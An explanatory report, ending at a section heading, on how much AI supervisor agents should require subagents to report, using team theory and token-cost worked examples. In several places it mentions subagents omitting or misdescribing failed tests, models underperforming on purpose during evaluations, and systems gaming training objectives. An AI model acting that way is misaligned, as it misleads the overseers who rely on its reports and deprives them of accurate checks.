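# How much reporting should supervisory AI agents demand from subordinate AI agents

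## AI supervisors, subordinates and what a report costs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools in a loop. For example, it opens a file or runs a program, reads the result and chooses its next step. In a hierarchy of agents, a supervisor splits a task into parts and assigns them to subordinates, which do the work and report back. Reports take effort to write and read, but skipping one may leave an error uncorrected. Economists and organisation theorists studied this trade-off in human firms for decades before it arose in software.

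AI agents now routinely supervise other AI agents. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents delegate, lists the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support this. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one supervisor and 999 subordinates that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Developers usually call the supervisor an orchestrator, lead or main agent, and the subordinates subagents, workers or helpers.

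### How the work and the reports travel

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at any step, a limit called its context window. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. Agents delegate partly to get around this limit. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on delegation in long research tasks, compares the window to a person's limited mental capacity and describes how an agent can hand off work that would overflow the window and take back only condensed results.

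Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes the sequence. The supervisor writes a message describing the subtask. The subordinate starts with a fresh context window that contains this message and usually the project's standing instructions, but not the supervisor's conversation or the files the supervisor has read. It then searches, edits and runs tests, and the intermediate results stay in its window. When it finishes, it sends the supervisor a summary. Claude Code saves the full transcript in a separate file.

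The summary is a report, meaning whatever a subordinate itself tells its supervisor about its work. The transcript is a log, meaning the system's full record of the subordinate's actions and their results. The subordinate decides what goes into its report but not what goes into the log.

Reports are short by design. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subordinate may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often returns only 1,000 to 2,000. A supervisor that read the rest would still get its subtasks done in parallel, but it would lose the other main benefit of delegating, which is saving space in its own context window.

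### What a report costs

Writing a report costs more per token than reading it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price of a current model as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those rates, a 500-token report costs two cents to write and less than half a cent to read. A log costs almost nothing extra to produce, because the system keeps what the subordinate generated or received anyway, so nearly all of its cost comes from reading it. These sums are small enough that a supervisor could ask for reports more or less freely if money were the only concern.

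Reports also use up the supervisor's attention, which is hard to increase. As the number of tokens in its context window grows, a model recalls any given item less accurately. Anthropic describes this effect as present in every model, though milder in some. This is partly because the model relates each token to every other, so n tokens produce n² pairs, which strains its ability to track them. A report on a finished database change therefore still takes up attention after the supervisor has moved on to the login page.

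Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order itself, which adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to its context during an unrelated technical diagnosis. If a separate agent does the lookup, the first one needs only 50 to 100 tokens of the result. The saving disappears when the returned results are long. The Claude Code documentation warns that many subordinates returning detailed results can use up a significant part of the supervisor's context.

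Reports also take time. A supervisor that needs a result before its next step has to wait for it, and when it needs results from several subordinates running at once, it has to wait for the slowest. A mid-task progress report adds a second delay, because the subordinate has to stop and write it.

It is uncertain how many tokens reporting uses overall. In Anthropic's testing, teams of agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. Anthropic attributes the extra tokens to duplicated context, coordination messages and handoff summaries, but doesn't say how much each contributes, so reports could account for a large or small share. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subordinates used more tokens on coordination than on the work. That result may reflect a poor division of labour as much as excessive reporting.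 Anthropic's remedy is to give one agent both a feature and its tests, which leaves less to report.

### What a missing report costs

Agents that don't communicate repeat each other's work, including dead ends. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share findings through a common directory and compared them with agents working alone. On a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. But independent agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or the task had no clear measure of progress. The communicating agents were also peers without assigned roles, so the experiment shows the value of the shared information more than the value of reporting it to a supervisor.

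The Fermat project supports the same conclusion. Martin and colleagues recount that the first attempts at an earlier formalization of the proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The later team of 1,000 agents shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work, so an agent could check whether a lemma was taken without anyone messaging the supervisor.

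Parts made separately may also fail to fit. An agent that writes tests for another agent's code does not know why that agent made certain choices, so it can test for the wrong behaviour. The supervisor can reduce some of this risk by giving better instructions at the start rather than demanding more reports. Anthropic notes that two agents can build two components in parallel if the supervisor first defines the interface between them.

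The most damaging omission is a failure that nobody notices, because other work then gets built on it. In older versions of Claude Code, when a usage limit or a repeated server error cut a subordinate off, the software could return the error message as if it were the subordinate's findings. Anthropic changed the software to report the failure to the supervisor, along with any partial output. The fix added very few tokens.

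### A running example

Suppose one supervisor directs eight coding subordinates, and each produces a 20,000-token log and a 500-token report. If one fails and the supervisor finds out only after other work depends on the faulty part, the rework takes 500,000 tokens.

| What the supervisor pays for | Tokens | Multiple of reading all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reading all eight reports | 4,000 | 1 |
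| Reading one log | 20,000 | 5 |
| Reading all eight logs | 160,000 | 40 |
| Rework after one failure found late | 500,000 | 125 |

These round numbers are illustrative, not measured, but their sizes are plausible. The logs are at the low end of Anthropic's "tens of thousands" of tokens, and the reports are somewhat shorter than its usual 1,000 to 2,000. The example also counts all tokens equally, ignoring the fivefold difference in price between writing and reading them.

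Reading all the logs uses about a third as many tokens as one late failure wastes. That may be worthwhile if failures are common, but not if they are rare. It may also be impractical. A sample entry in the Claude Code documentation shows an agent compacting its context (replacing the contents with a summary to free up room) at about 167,000 tokens. Eight logs would nearly fill a window of that size before the supervisor had done anything else. A model with a larger window could hold them, but recall gets worse as the context gets longer.

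The reports take so few resources by comparison that a supervisor should almost always read them. Their value depends on what the subordinates include.

### Honest ignorance and false reports

Suppose one of the eight changes the format in which the program stores dates, and the supervisor is never told. The subordinate may be honest but unaware that another part of the program reads those dates, and may have left the change out because it looked minor. In that case the subordinate has information the supervisor needs, and a better question or a slightly longer report would bring it out. Team theory, a branch of economics about people who share a goal but know different things, deals with this case.

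The change may instead have broken a test that the report omits or describes as passed. Asking for more detail does not help much in this case, since a subordinate that wrote 500 misleading tokens can as easily write 2,000. The supervisor needs evidence that the subordinate did not write, such as the log, the test run itself, or a check by another agent. In the running example, this raises the number of tokens per subordinate from 500 to as many as 20,000.

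A supervisor may be unable to tell the two cases apart, because a report with a gap reads the same whatever caused the gap. An agent can also make a false statement without a motive. Older versions of Claude Code sometimes announced a background subordinate's results before it had finished its work, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the supervising agent stood to gain.

Motives do matter when agents work for different people. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues built four simulated settings in which several users shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, and some agents made unsupported claims about other people. The eight coding subordinates are in an easier position because they all serve one supervisor. Their arrangement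 is also close to the kind of cooperation that agents already manage well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they meet as peers with no clear hierarchy. A shared supervisor removes one source of conflict, but training may still not have made the subordinates truthful about their own failures.

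### How *Intelligent AI Delegation* poses the question

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the fullest recent attempt to apply these ideas to AI. It proposes a framework and reports no experiment, so it is useful for how it frames the problem. It argues that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as splitting a task, and that the terms of the transfer must include how the delegating agent will monitor the work.

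The specification of a subtask must state how often the subordinate reports progress, and the supervisor and subordinate should agree on this before work starts. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events. The best choice depends on properties of the task, such as how much harm a failure would do, whether that harm could be undone, and how easy the result is to check. A subordinate tidying up code with good test coverage could report in one line, while one about to delete a database table should probably report that before acting.

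Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can direct effectively, from management research. They use it to ask how many supervisors a given number of working agents needs, and how many agents a human can oversee without fatigue or too many mistakes. The answer depends on the task and on how the organisation weighs cost against reliability. An AI supervisor has its own "computational span of control", because limits on its speed and computing power can make it a bottleneck. If the Fermat team's 999 subordinates had each sent one 500-token report, the supervisor would have had about half a million tokens to read, as many as in the rework after a late failure.

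The second idea they borrow is the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates to another (the agent) whose motives differ and who may withhold information. They write that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified training objective can produce similar behaviour, for instance when a system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They also cite controlled experiments in which models underperformed on purpose during evaluations, and they expect a different kind of problem once agents act for different users and companies. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites an argument that the standard economic remedies of monitoring, incentives and enforcement may not work on agents that act so fast and so opaquely.

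The framework distinguishes checking the outcome of a subordinate's work from checking the process. It also distinguishes asking a subordinate for its status from watching for changes in a shared file system, which takes none of the subordinate's time but is less precise. In a chain where A delegates to B and B to C, A may be unable to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B send A a signed summary of C's performance, so that A in effect monitors how well B monitors C. A then has little to read, but relies entirely on B's monitoring.

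Many of the remaining mechanisms, such as competitive bids, contracts with automatic penalties, and cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct, are meant for parties who don't know each other and meet in a market. A supervisor with eight subordinates on its own system needs few of them. It can already open every log, but it doesn't have enough context space to read them all.

Two of the framework's smaller ideas fit that supervisor better. One is "delegation overhead", the combined effort of negotiating, checking and the supervisor's own reasoning, which implies that an agent should do a task itself if the task is small and low-risk enough. The other is a rule to keep splitting a task until each piece has an output that someone can verify precisely. Where that is possible, a passing test can replace several paragraphs of explanation. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue,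 in which human overseers who get too many approval requests start to approve them without looking.

The framework names the quantities to weigh but puts no numbers on them. *AOrchestra* (2026), which describes a supervisor that creates subordinates as it needs them, writes the trade-off into the supervisor's objective. A cost term covers tokens, tool calls, delay or money, and a parameter, λ, which someone still has to choose, sets how heavily that term counts against performance. The running example avoids choosing λ by measuring both reports and failures in tokens. If rework takes 500,000 tokens, a supervisor can compare the tokens it would use to read reports with those it would expect to lose to rework by not reading them, provided it has some idea of how often its subordinates fail.

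## When a report is worth its cost

Team theory offers a way to calculate whether a report is worth making. Jacob Marschak set out the theory in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) as a first step towards a scientific account of organisations, starting with an especially simple kind. His later book with Roy Radner, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (as quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). Team members have no reason to mislead one another, but they see different things and each has to act on what it sees.

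This fits honest subordinates well, and the early theorists already pictured managers as machines. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) imagine an engineer who programs "a set of computers and communication channels of limited capacity" to get the most out of the whole system. Because capacity is limited, the engineer can't use all the relevant information and has to decide what to send.

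### Payoff, decision rules and information structure

The state, s, is everything that affects the result but that the members do not control, such as which of the eight coding subordinates has made a mistake. The information structure, η, specifies what each member knows when it acts. In state s, member i knows ηᵢ(s). A decision rule, δᵢ, assigns an action to each thing that member i might know. The payoff, u, is a single number for the whole team that depends on everyone's actions and on the state. In the running example, the payoff is the negative of the number of tokens used.

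For a given information structure, the best payoff the team can expect is

Ω(η) = max over δ of E[ u( δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(s)), s ) ],

where E is the average over states, weighted by their probabilities. A report changes the information structure, because the supervisor now knows something that only the subordinate knew before. The net value of the report is

Ω(with the report) − Ω(without it) − the cost of the report.

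Each Ω uses the best decision rules for its information structure. The comparison is therefore with a supervisor that does as well as it can without the report, perhaps by checking the work some other way.

Finding the best rules can be hard because each member's best rule depends on everyone else's. Radner's *Team Decision Problems* (1962) identified an easier case. As restated in Ui's *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (2008), it requires a payoff that is smooth and concave, which means roughly that each further step in one direction gains less than the last. Under some technical conditions, a set of rules is then the best for the team if no member can improve it by slightly changing its own rule.

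Software often fails to meet this condition. Two subordinates that both write dates in an old format may each be right not to switch alone, even when the program would work better if both did. More reports won't necessarily get them both to switch, but an instruction from the supervisor will.

### Reports that change no decision

Suppose only the supervisor has a decision to make. It picks the action with the best average payoff, taking the report's contents into account if it has the report. If the same action is best whatever the report contains, Ω is the same with and without the report, and the team has used the report's tokens without gaining anything. A 500-token account of how a subordinate organised its code may be accurate and interesting, but if the supervisor would accept the code regardless, the account's net value is minus 500 tokens.

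The same reasoning counts against sending everything to the centre. In *Organization Structure* (2006), Thomas Marschak calls that wasteful because the organisation would not need much of what its members sent.

If a team shares a goal and its supervisor can ignore a report without being affected by it, the report can't leave the team worse off, apart from the resources used to write and read it. Ui points out that the shared goal matters, because more information can leave people with different goals worse off. The other condition can also fail, because a language model can't always ignore what it reads. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) spread the facts needed for a decision among several agents. On a set of tax problems, the team made better decisions when agents that held none of those facts sent no messages. An irrelevant report can therefore do harm beyond the tokens it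 uses.

A report that arrives after the decision is useless, however thorough it is. According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), Marschak and Radner also analysed the trade-off between timely and complete information. If a subordinate has changed the date format, one line now may be more useful than a full explanation after the other seven have written code that reads dates.

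### The running example with honest subordinates

Suppose each of the eight subordinates has a 5% chance of failing. Suppose also that checking a subordinate's log reveals any failure, and that a failure found in time causes no further harm.

Without reports, the supervisor can either accept the work unchecked or check the log. Accepting it unchecked carries a 5% chance of 500,000 tokens of rework, an average of 25,000 tokens per subordinate. Checking the log takes 20,000 tokens, so it is slightly better.

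Now suppose each subordinate sends a 500-token report that honestly flags whether its work failed. The supervisor reads every report and opens only the flagged logs. On average, it reads 500 plus 5% of 20,000, or 1,500 tokens per subordinate.

| What the supervisor does | Expected tokens per subordinate | For all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the work unchecked | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Checks every log | 20,000 | 160,000 |
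| Reads an honest flag and checks flagged logs | 1,500 | 12,000 |

The flag saves a net 18,500 tokens per subordinate because the supervisor acts differently depending on what the flag shows. If a 500-token report read the same after success and failure, the supervisor would still have to check every log, using 20,500 tokens in total.

These results depend on the failure rate. At 4%, accepting the work and checking it are equally good, because the expected loss from accepting is 4% of 500,000, which equals the 20,000 needed to check. Below that rate, a supervisor without reports should accept the work. The flag is worth most at 4%, where a supervisor without it has no reason to prefer either option, and it is still worth requesting down to a failure rate of about 0.1%.

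Honest subordinates may also fail without noticing. Suppose a subordinate notices a share q of its failures and never raises a false alarm. If the supervisor trusts unflagged work, the cost is 500 for the report, 1,000q for checking flagged logs and 25,000(1 − q) for unnoticed failures.

| Share of its failures the subordinate notices | Supervisor's best response to unflagged work | Expected tokens |
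|---|---|---|
| 20% | Check it anyway | 20,500 |
| 50% | Accept it | 13,500 |
| 80% | Accept it | 6,300 |
| 100% | Accept it | 1,500 |

If the subordinate notices only 20% of its failures, the flag is worthless. Unflagged work still fails slightly more than 4% of the time, so the supervisor checks everything, as it would without the flag. The flag starts to affect the supervisor's decisions when the subordinate notices about 21% of its failures, and it covers its cost at about 23%.

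Economists have found this pattern more generally. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* describes a 1984 result by Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that, in a seemingly general model, the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. If information is useful at all, its returns must then increase over some range, though Radner and Stiglitz also gave examples in which they don't. A supervisor that shortens a report to save tokens can therefore remove all of its value. If writing a 1,000-token report made the subordinate run its tests and notice 80% of its failures, expected token use would be 6,800, about a third of what it would be with a 500-token report that led it to notice 20%.

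The calculation takes the failure rate as known and the flag as honest, so it doesn't cover subordinates that conceal failures.

### When the agents' actions interact

So far only the supervisor has acted on the reports, but subordinates also make choices, and what one learns may matter to another. Reports between agents are worth nothing if the payoff is a sum of separate parts, each depending only on one agent's action and what that agent already sees. For example, the other seven agents don't need to know that a date format has changed if none of their code reads dates.

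When actions do interact, the kind of interaction affects who should know what. Ui works through a result by the economist Jacques Crémer (1990) about two agents who estimate the same unknown quantity and act on their estimates. They can both rely on one noisy observation, or each can make a separate observation of the same quality. In a team, the part of the expected payoff that depends on information is

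4ξ² / [ (1 − ρ)(ξ + φ) + ψ ].

Here ξ is the variance of the unknown quantity, φ is the variance of any error the agents share, and ψ is the variance of the errors they make separately. The parameter ρ measures how the agents' actions interact. It is positive if a larger action by one agent makes a larger action by the other more worthwhile, and negative if it makes the other's larger action less worthwhile.

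With ξ = 1, an error variance of 1 and ρ = 0.5, the agents get 4 from a shared observation and about 2.7 from separate ones. If ρ = −0.5, they get about 1.3 from a shared observation and 1.6 from separate ones. At ρ = 0, sharing the observation makes no difference. A shared observation is better when ρ is positive because the agents have to match each other, and a common mistake does less harm than two different ones. When ρ is negative, one agent's effort replaces the other's, so separate mistakes partly cancel out.

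Two subordinates writing opposite ends of an interface are in the first position, and should work from the same description even if it has flaws. Two looking for the cause of the same bug are probably closer to the second, and may do better with different leads. Crémer's comparison keeps each agent's accuracy fixed, so it doesn't show that exchanging leads would hurt the agents looking for the bug. It does suggest that a supervisor with limited capacity should first circulate findings among agents whose work has to fit together.

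Interaction doesn't always call for long reports. Groves and Radner study a manager who divides a scarce resource among several enterprises. Each enterprise has two private facts about its production, and the manager knows the total supply. In one arrangement, the manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with a single number, the amount it would want at that price. In another, the manager shares the supply figure and each enterprise reports both facts. The two arrangements give the same expected output, because the best allocation depends on each enterprise's two facts only through one combination of them, which can be worked out from the amount it asks for. As the number of enterprises grows, the percentage loss compared with everybody knowing everything shrinks to zero.

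A supervisor dividing a token budget among eight subordinates may likewise need only one number from each. But Groves and Radner assume quadratic production functions and statistically independent local conditions, and the manager in their model already knows how to interpret the number. A coding supervisor may not know why a subordinate wants 50,000 more tokens, and the reason could change the supervisor's decision.

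### A ceiling on what delegation can achieve

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies team theory to language models. It treats a group of agents as a network in which messages flow only forward, towards an agent that takes the final action. All the agents share some information, such as the user's request. Other information, such as the output of a test or a database query, reaches one agent from outside.

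They prove that no such network can expect to do better than a central decision maker who sees all the same information and uses it perfectly. Messages between agents can rearrange or lose information but can't create any, so the network's final action depends only on the signals that came in and on chance. The central decision maker could therefore reproduce whatever the network does, and may be able to improve on it.

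New information from outside raises the best performance that agents can reach. An agent that runs a test may add such information, but one that only rereads and criticises a transcript does not. In an experiment with questions about 200 invented entities, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 24.3% correctly alone and 82.7% with a lookup tool. Access to Wikipedia did not help on 200 ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the model scored 87.2% with it and 90.7% without it.

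The central decision maker in the proof reads everything without effort or error. A real supervisor needs effort to read and makes mistakes, so a team can beat a real single agent while staying below the ideal one. The theorem is therefore not, on its own, an argument against delegating. Rereading can also help a real model that missed something the first time. In practice, the theorem is useful for working out whether a team of agents beat a single agent because it was better organised or because it had more information. Ao and colleagues argue that many comparisons don't distinguish the two.

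They also measure what communication costs. Let π_H be the probabilities that a decision maker would assign with all the information, and π_M the probabilities it assigns after receiving only a message. Suppose its task is to state probabilities, and its score rewards stating the true ones. The loss from communication then equals the average divergence between π_H and π_M. Under the Brier score, which penalises squared errors, the loss is

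E‖π_H − π_M‖².

Under logarithmic scoring, the loss from relying on a message is the information about the outcome that the message left out. In a chain of agents, the losses at each step add up.

In the running example, a supervisor that has read the log knows whether the work failed, while a supervisor with no report believes there is a 5% chance that it did. The average squared distance between those beliefs, summed over the two outcomes, is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095. An honest and accurate one-word flag reduces the distance to zero, because it is as informative as the 20,000-token log about whether the work failed. A short report therefore doesn't necessarily lose much information.

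Distorted beliefs don't always lead to worse decisions, though. A supervisor choosing between accepting and checking work will make the same choice if a vague report moves its estimate of failure from 10% to 20%, because both are above the 4% at which checking becomes worthwhile. The scoring formula counts that shift as a loss, even though it doesn't change the team's payoff.

Ao and colleagues used the same 200 multiple-choice questions to test how relaying messages between agents affects accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.7% when it saw the question directly, 41.2% at the end of a two-agent chain, 43.5% with three agents and 22.5% with five, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Most real teams should expect smaller drops, because later agents in the test saw only the previous agent's message, and the first agent in the three-agent chain was told not to answer the question. A subordinate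 that had done the work would normally include its answer.

On 50 of the questions, a three-agent chain that passed four probabilities between agents scored 75.2%, while one that passed prose scored 58.1%. This seems to favour structured reports, but the agents passing probabilities were also estimating the answer from the start, so format may not explain the whole difference.

### When a probability is enough

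A supervisor can keep reports short by asking each subordinate only how likely its work is to be correct. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows when this works and when it fails completely. In its opening example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. The supervisor can't tell from these reports whether the connectors match, but could if each agent named the connector it saw.

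Chu and Shen built three synthetic tasks in which they could calculate the correct probability exactly:

- **Monitoring.** Three agents each have a reading from a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see a shared inspection. They have to judge whether a machine is faulty.
- **Compatibility.** One agent has the requirements of an order and another has the specifications of a product, including connector, capacity and temperature. They have to judge whether the product fits.
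- **Lookup.** One agent has an error code and another has a manual of 16 or 64 entries. They have to find out whether that code calls for service.

In some runs the agents reported probabilities, which a fixed formula combined. In others they sent facts to a final model that made the prediction. A fixed rule selected those facts, the agents chose them, or one agent asked questions and the other replied. The main tests used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, with limits of 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens on the messages delivered. The following results held for both models at 64 tokens.

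| Task | Probabilities only | Facts chosen by a fixed rule | Facts sent after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Exact in all 32 patterns | As accurate as probabilities | Not tested |
| Compatibility | 44 of 60 correct | 60 of 60 | Not tested |
| Lookup | 52 of 100 correct | 74 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Probabilities are enough in monitoring because, given the machine's true state, each sensor errs independently. The correct combination multiplies the odds that the agents report and divides out the extra copies of the shared evidence:

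joint odds = (product of the n reported odds) / (odds from shared evidence alone)ⁿ⁻¹.

If the shared inspection is uninformative and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying these odds gives 343 to 27, or about a 93% probability of a fault, while averaging the reports would give 70%. So a supervisor that asks for probabilities also needs the right way to combine them and needs to know how much evidence its subordinates share.

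In the compatibility task, both Qwen models reported exactly correct probabilities but still got 16 of the 60 cases wrong because of the report format. Chu and Shen confirmed this in another task by varying how much information the probabilities left out. Across nine settings, the larger model's extra loss was within 0.020 of the predicted value, on a scale where complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question gives a loss of 0.693. The smaller model departed further from the predictions because it also made its own mistakes.

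The eight coding subordinates can run into both situations. If their parts fail for unrelated reasons and each has a 95% chance of working, the supervisor can multiply the probabilities to get a 66% chance that all eight work. But if one subordinate writes dates and another reads them, their confidence in their own parts may be weak evidence of whether the formats match. Each has to name the format it used, which takes perhaps ten tokens and would be missed by a request for a confidence score.

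Sending facts works only if the sender picks the right ones. In the compatibility task, agents that took turns under the 64-token limit got 50 cases right with the smaller model and 53 with the larger. The first speaker had three relevant facts, but the guidance was to send at most two, and it often left out the temperature requirement. When the same models received all the facts, they made no errors.

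In the lookup task, the agent with the manual can't know which entry matters until the other agent sends it the code. Without that question, it can guarantee an exact answer only by sending a message that grows in proportion to the manual. With the question, the agents need only seven bits for a 64-entry manual, six for the code and one for the answer. The advantage of asking disappeared when both agents knew the code from the start, and also when a program compressed the manual enough to send it whole.

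Even a complete message can fail if the receiver can't use it. With a compressed manual of 1,024 entries, the larger model received every entry within 256 tokens but still got only 22 of 25 questions right. It got all 25 after Chu and Shen raised its reasoning allowance from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Gemma-4-E4B, a model from a different family, had trouble at an earlier step, never passing on the question in 32 of 50 exchanges. It did slightly worse with questions than without them.

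The limits on what a probability can convey apply however capable the model is. The execution errors were observed in small models on artificial tasks and are probably less common in stronger models.

In the lookup task, asking first cut the larger model's delivered messages from 61 tokens to 28, but it also required three model calls instead of one. Total use, including reasoning, rose from 4,680 tokens to 12,203, which is still less than the 20,000 tokens of a single log in the running example.

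## Regular reports, exception reports and reports on request

So far, each subordinate has reported once, when it finished. A supervisor can also require reports on a schedule, at milestones, or only when something goes wrong, or it can request them only when it has a question. It can also have subordinates leave notes in shared files. These arrangements differ in who decides when to share information, and so in what the supervisor can conclude when it hears nothing.

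| Reporting rule | Who decides that information moves | What silence means | Where the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | The supervisor, when it sets the schedule | After a report is due, something is wrong | Most reports change no decision, and bad news waits for the next one |
| Milestones | The supervisor picks them; the subordinate judges when it has reached one | The subordinate is working, stuck or has crashed | A subordinate can use up its budget before the first milestone |
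| By exception | The subordinate | All is normal, or the subordinate missed the problem or crashed | The subordinate doesn't know what matters to others |
| On request | The supervisor | The supervisor hasn't asked | The supervisor doesn't know what to ask |
| Shared files | The writer, then each reader | Nobody has written, or nobody has looked | Notes go out of date and urgent news sits unread |

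### Schedules, milestones, questions and shared files

A fixed schedule needs no judgement about what is worth reporting, but it can easily require too much reporting. Suppose one of the eight coding subordinates has 20,000 tokens of work and a 5% chance of failing, and that a failure is equally likely at any point and wastes all the work from then until the next report. With only a final report, the expected waste is 500 tokens. A 100-token report at the halfway point cuts that to 250, for a net saving of 150. Two evenly spaced interim reports save about 133, three save 75 and four save nothing. More reports would be worthwhile if other subordinates were building on the work while it was in progress.

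A milestone report such as "The login tests pass" can give a supervisor better evidence than "I have used 10,000 tokens". But a subordinate going in circles may never reach the milestone, so a rule that requires milestone reports also needs a token limit.

The first milestone should usually come after the subordinate has done some exploration. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these problems when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. A supervisor that collects all questions before work starts will therefore miss many of the important ones.

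Reports on request suit a supervisor that knows what it needs. Thomas Marschak describes a procedure in which a central agent announces a proposal and each member answers yes or no, using what it privately knows. The announcements stop when everyone says yes. A coding supervisor could propose a date format to eight subordinates this way and get a one-word reply from each. But a "no" would require another round and wouldn't show the supervisor what to propose next.

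Shared files let agents exchange information without interrupting each other. This works well for facts that several agents may need at unpredictable times, such as which lemmas the agents on the Fermat project had already claimed. Shared files are a poor way to report emergencies, which may require an interruption. Also, if an agent crashes after claiming a task, the claim it left in the file can keep other agents from taking the task over.

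### When an exception is worth reporting

Exception reporting should use fewer resources than scheduled reporting because the subordinate reports only what matters. A small model shows how much it can save. Let x be how far a subordinate's situation departs from what the supervisor expected, such as an overrun on its token budget, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of zero and values between −1 and 1 about 68% of the time. The supervisor acts on its estimate of x, and its loss is the square of the error in that estimate. Each report adds c to the loss and gives the supervisor the exact value of x. Without a report, the supervisor assumes x = 0.

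Staying silent therefore costs x², and reporting costs c. The subordinate should report when

x² > c, or equivalently |x| > √c.

The expected cost of this rule is the cost of the reports plus the errors that remain:

c · P(|x| > √c) + E[x² · 1{|x| ≤ √c}],

where the last factor is 1 when the subordinate stays silent and 0 otherwise.

| Cost of a report, c | Always report | Never report | Report when x² > c | Share of cases reported |
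|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 (0.32 in reports, 0.20 in error) | 32% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.92 (0.18 in reports, 0.74 in error) | 4.6% |

When c = 1, the threshold rule costs about half as much as either alternative. Sending the same number of reports at random would cost 1, so the whole saving comes from choosing the right cases. When c = 4, the rule costs only 8% less than never reporting, so a supervisor might reasonably ask for no reports.

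Under this rule, the supervisor also learns from silence. If c = 1 and it hears nothing, it knows that x lies between −1 and 1, which reduces its average squared error from 1 to 0.29. This works only if both sides know the rule. If the subordinate reported only values below −1, silence would mean that things were going slightly better than expected, and the best estimate of x would be about 0.29 instead of zero.

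Marschak and Radner, in *Economic Theory of Teams*, treat exception reporting as one of the information structures a team can choose. Under this structure, the supervisor knows the value of a variable when it is exceptional and otherwise knows only that it is ordinary.

The subordinate needs to know how much a deviation matters. If a deviation of size x causes the supervisor a loss of kx², reporting it is worthwhile when kx² exceeds c, the burden of a report. A subordinate that changes a date format may see that x is tiny but not know that k is huge. The supervisor can indicate where k is large by listing changes that always require a report, such as edits to a shared interface.

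Management researchers had the same difficulty. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that very little had been published on what an exception is, and proposed "a significant change with an identifiable cause". Requiring an identifiable cause would be a mistake for coding agents, because a test that fails for no apparent reason is worth reporting. Experienced managers don't necessarily find good rules by judgement either. In *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, sixty business and government executives designed an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. Few made any calculations, and 10% recommended the solution that team theory identifies as best.

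Software can apply some thresholds. Montazemi, Conrath and Higgins (1987), in *Exception Reporting Information System for Ill-Structured Decision Problems*, combined statistical quality control with maps of how managers reasoned about their subordinates' performance. In a test with ten managers, the system detected over 97% of exceptions and never flagged expected performance. The test was small and the job very different, but a program watching a coding agent's log could likewise flag a failed test or an edit outside the assigned folder. The subordinate would then have less discretion over what gets reported to its supervisor. A fixed threshold also saves the supervisor from going back over its plan. *A Positive Theory of Accounting-Based Management by Exception* (2022) models thresholds in company budgets as sparing managers from retrieving the details of earlier planning.

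A supervisor that detects an exception still has to decide when to act on it. Air traffic controllers who worked through incidents under a proposed exception-based system had trouble justifying an early intervention and carrying out a late one. A supervisor that steps in after 18,000 of a subordinate's 20,000 tokens has a similar problem, because it has to understand the work before it can correct it.

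Exception reporting is risky for final reports, and it saves few tokens. If successful subordinates in the running example sent nothing, expected token use per subordinate would fall from 1,500 to 1,025. But a supervisor that treated silence as success would also accept the work of any subordinate that crashed. At 500,000 tokens of rework per failure, one silent crash in about 1,050 subordinates would cancel the saving. Having subordinates send a five-token message when they finish would keep most of the saving and avoid this risk, but it wouldn't help the supervisor detect a subordinate that reports success after failing.

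### One batch or several questions

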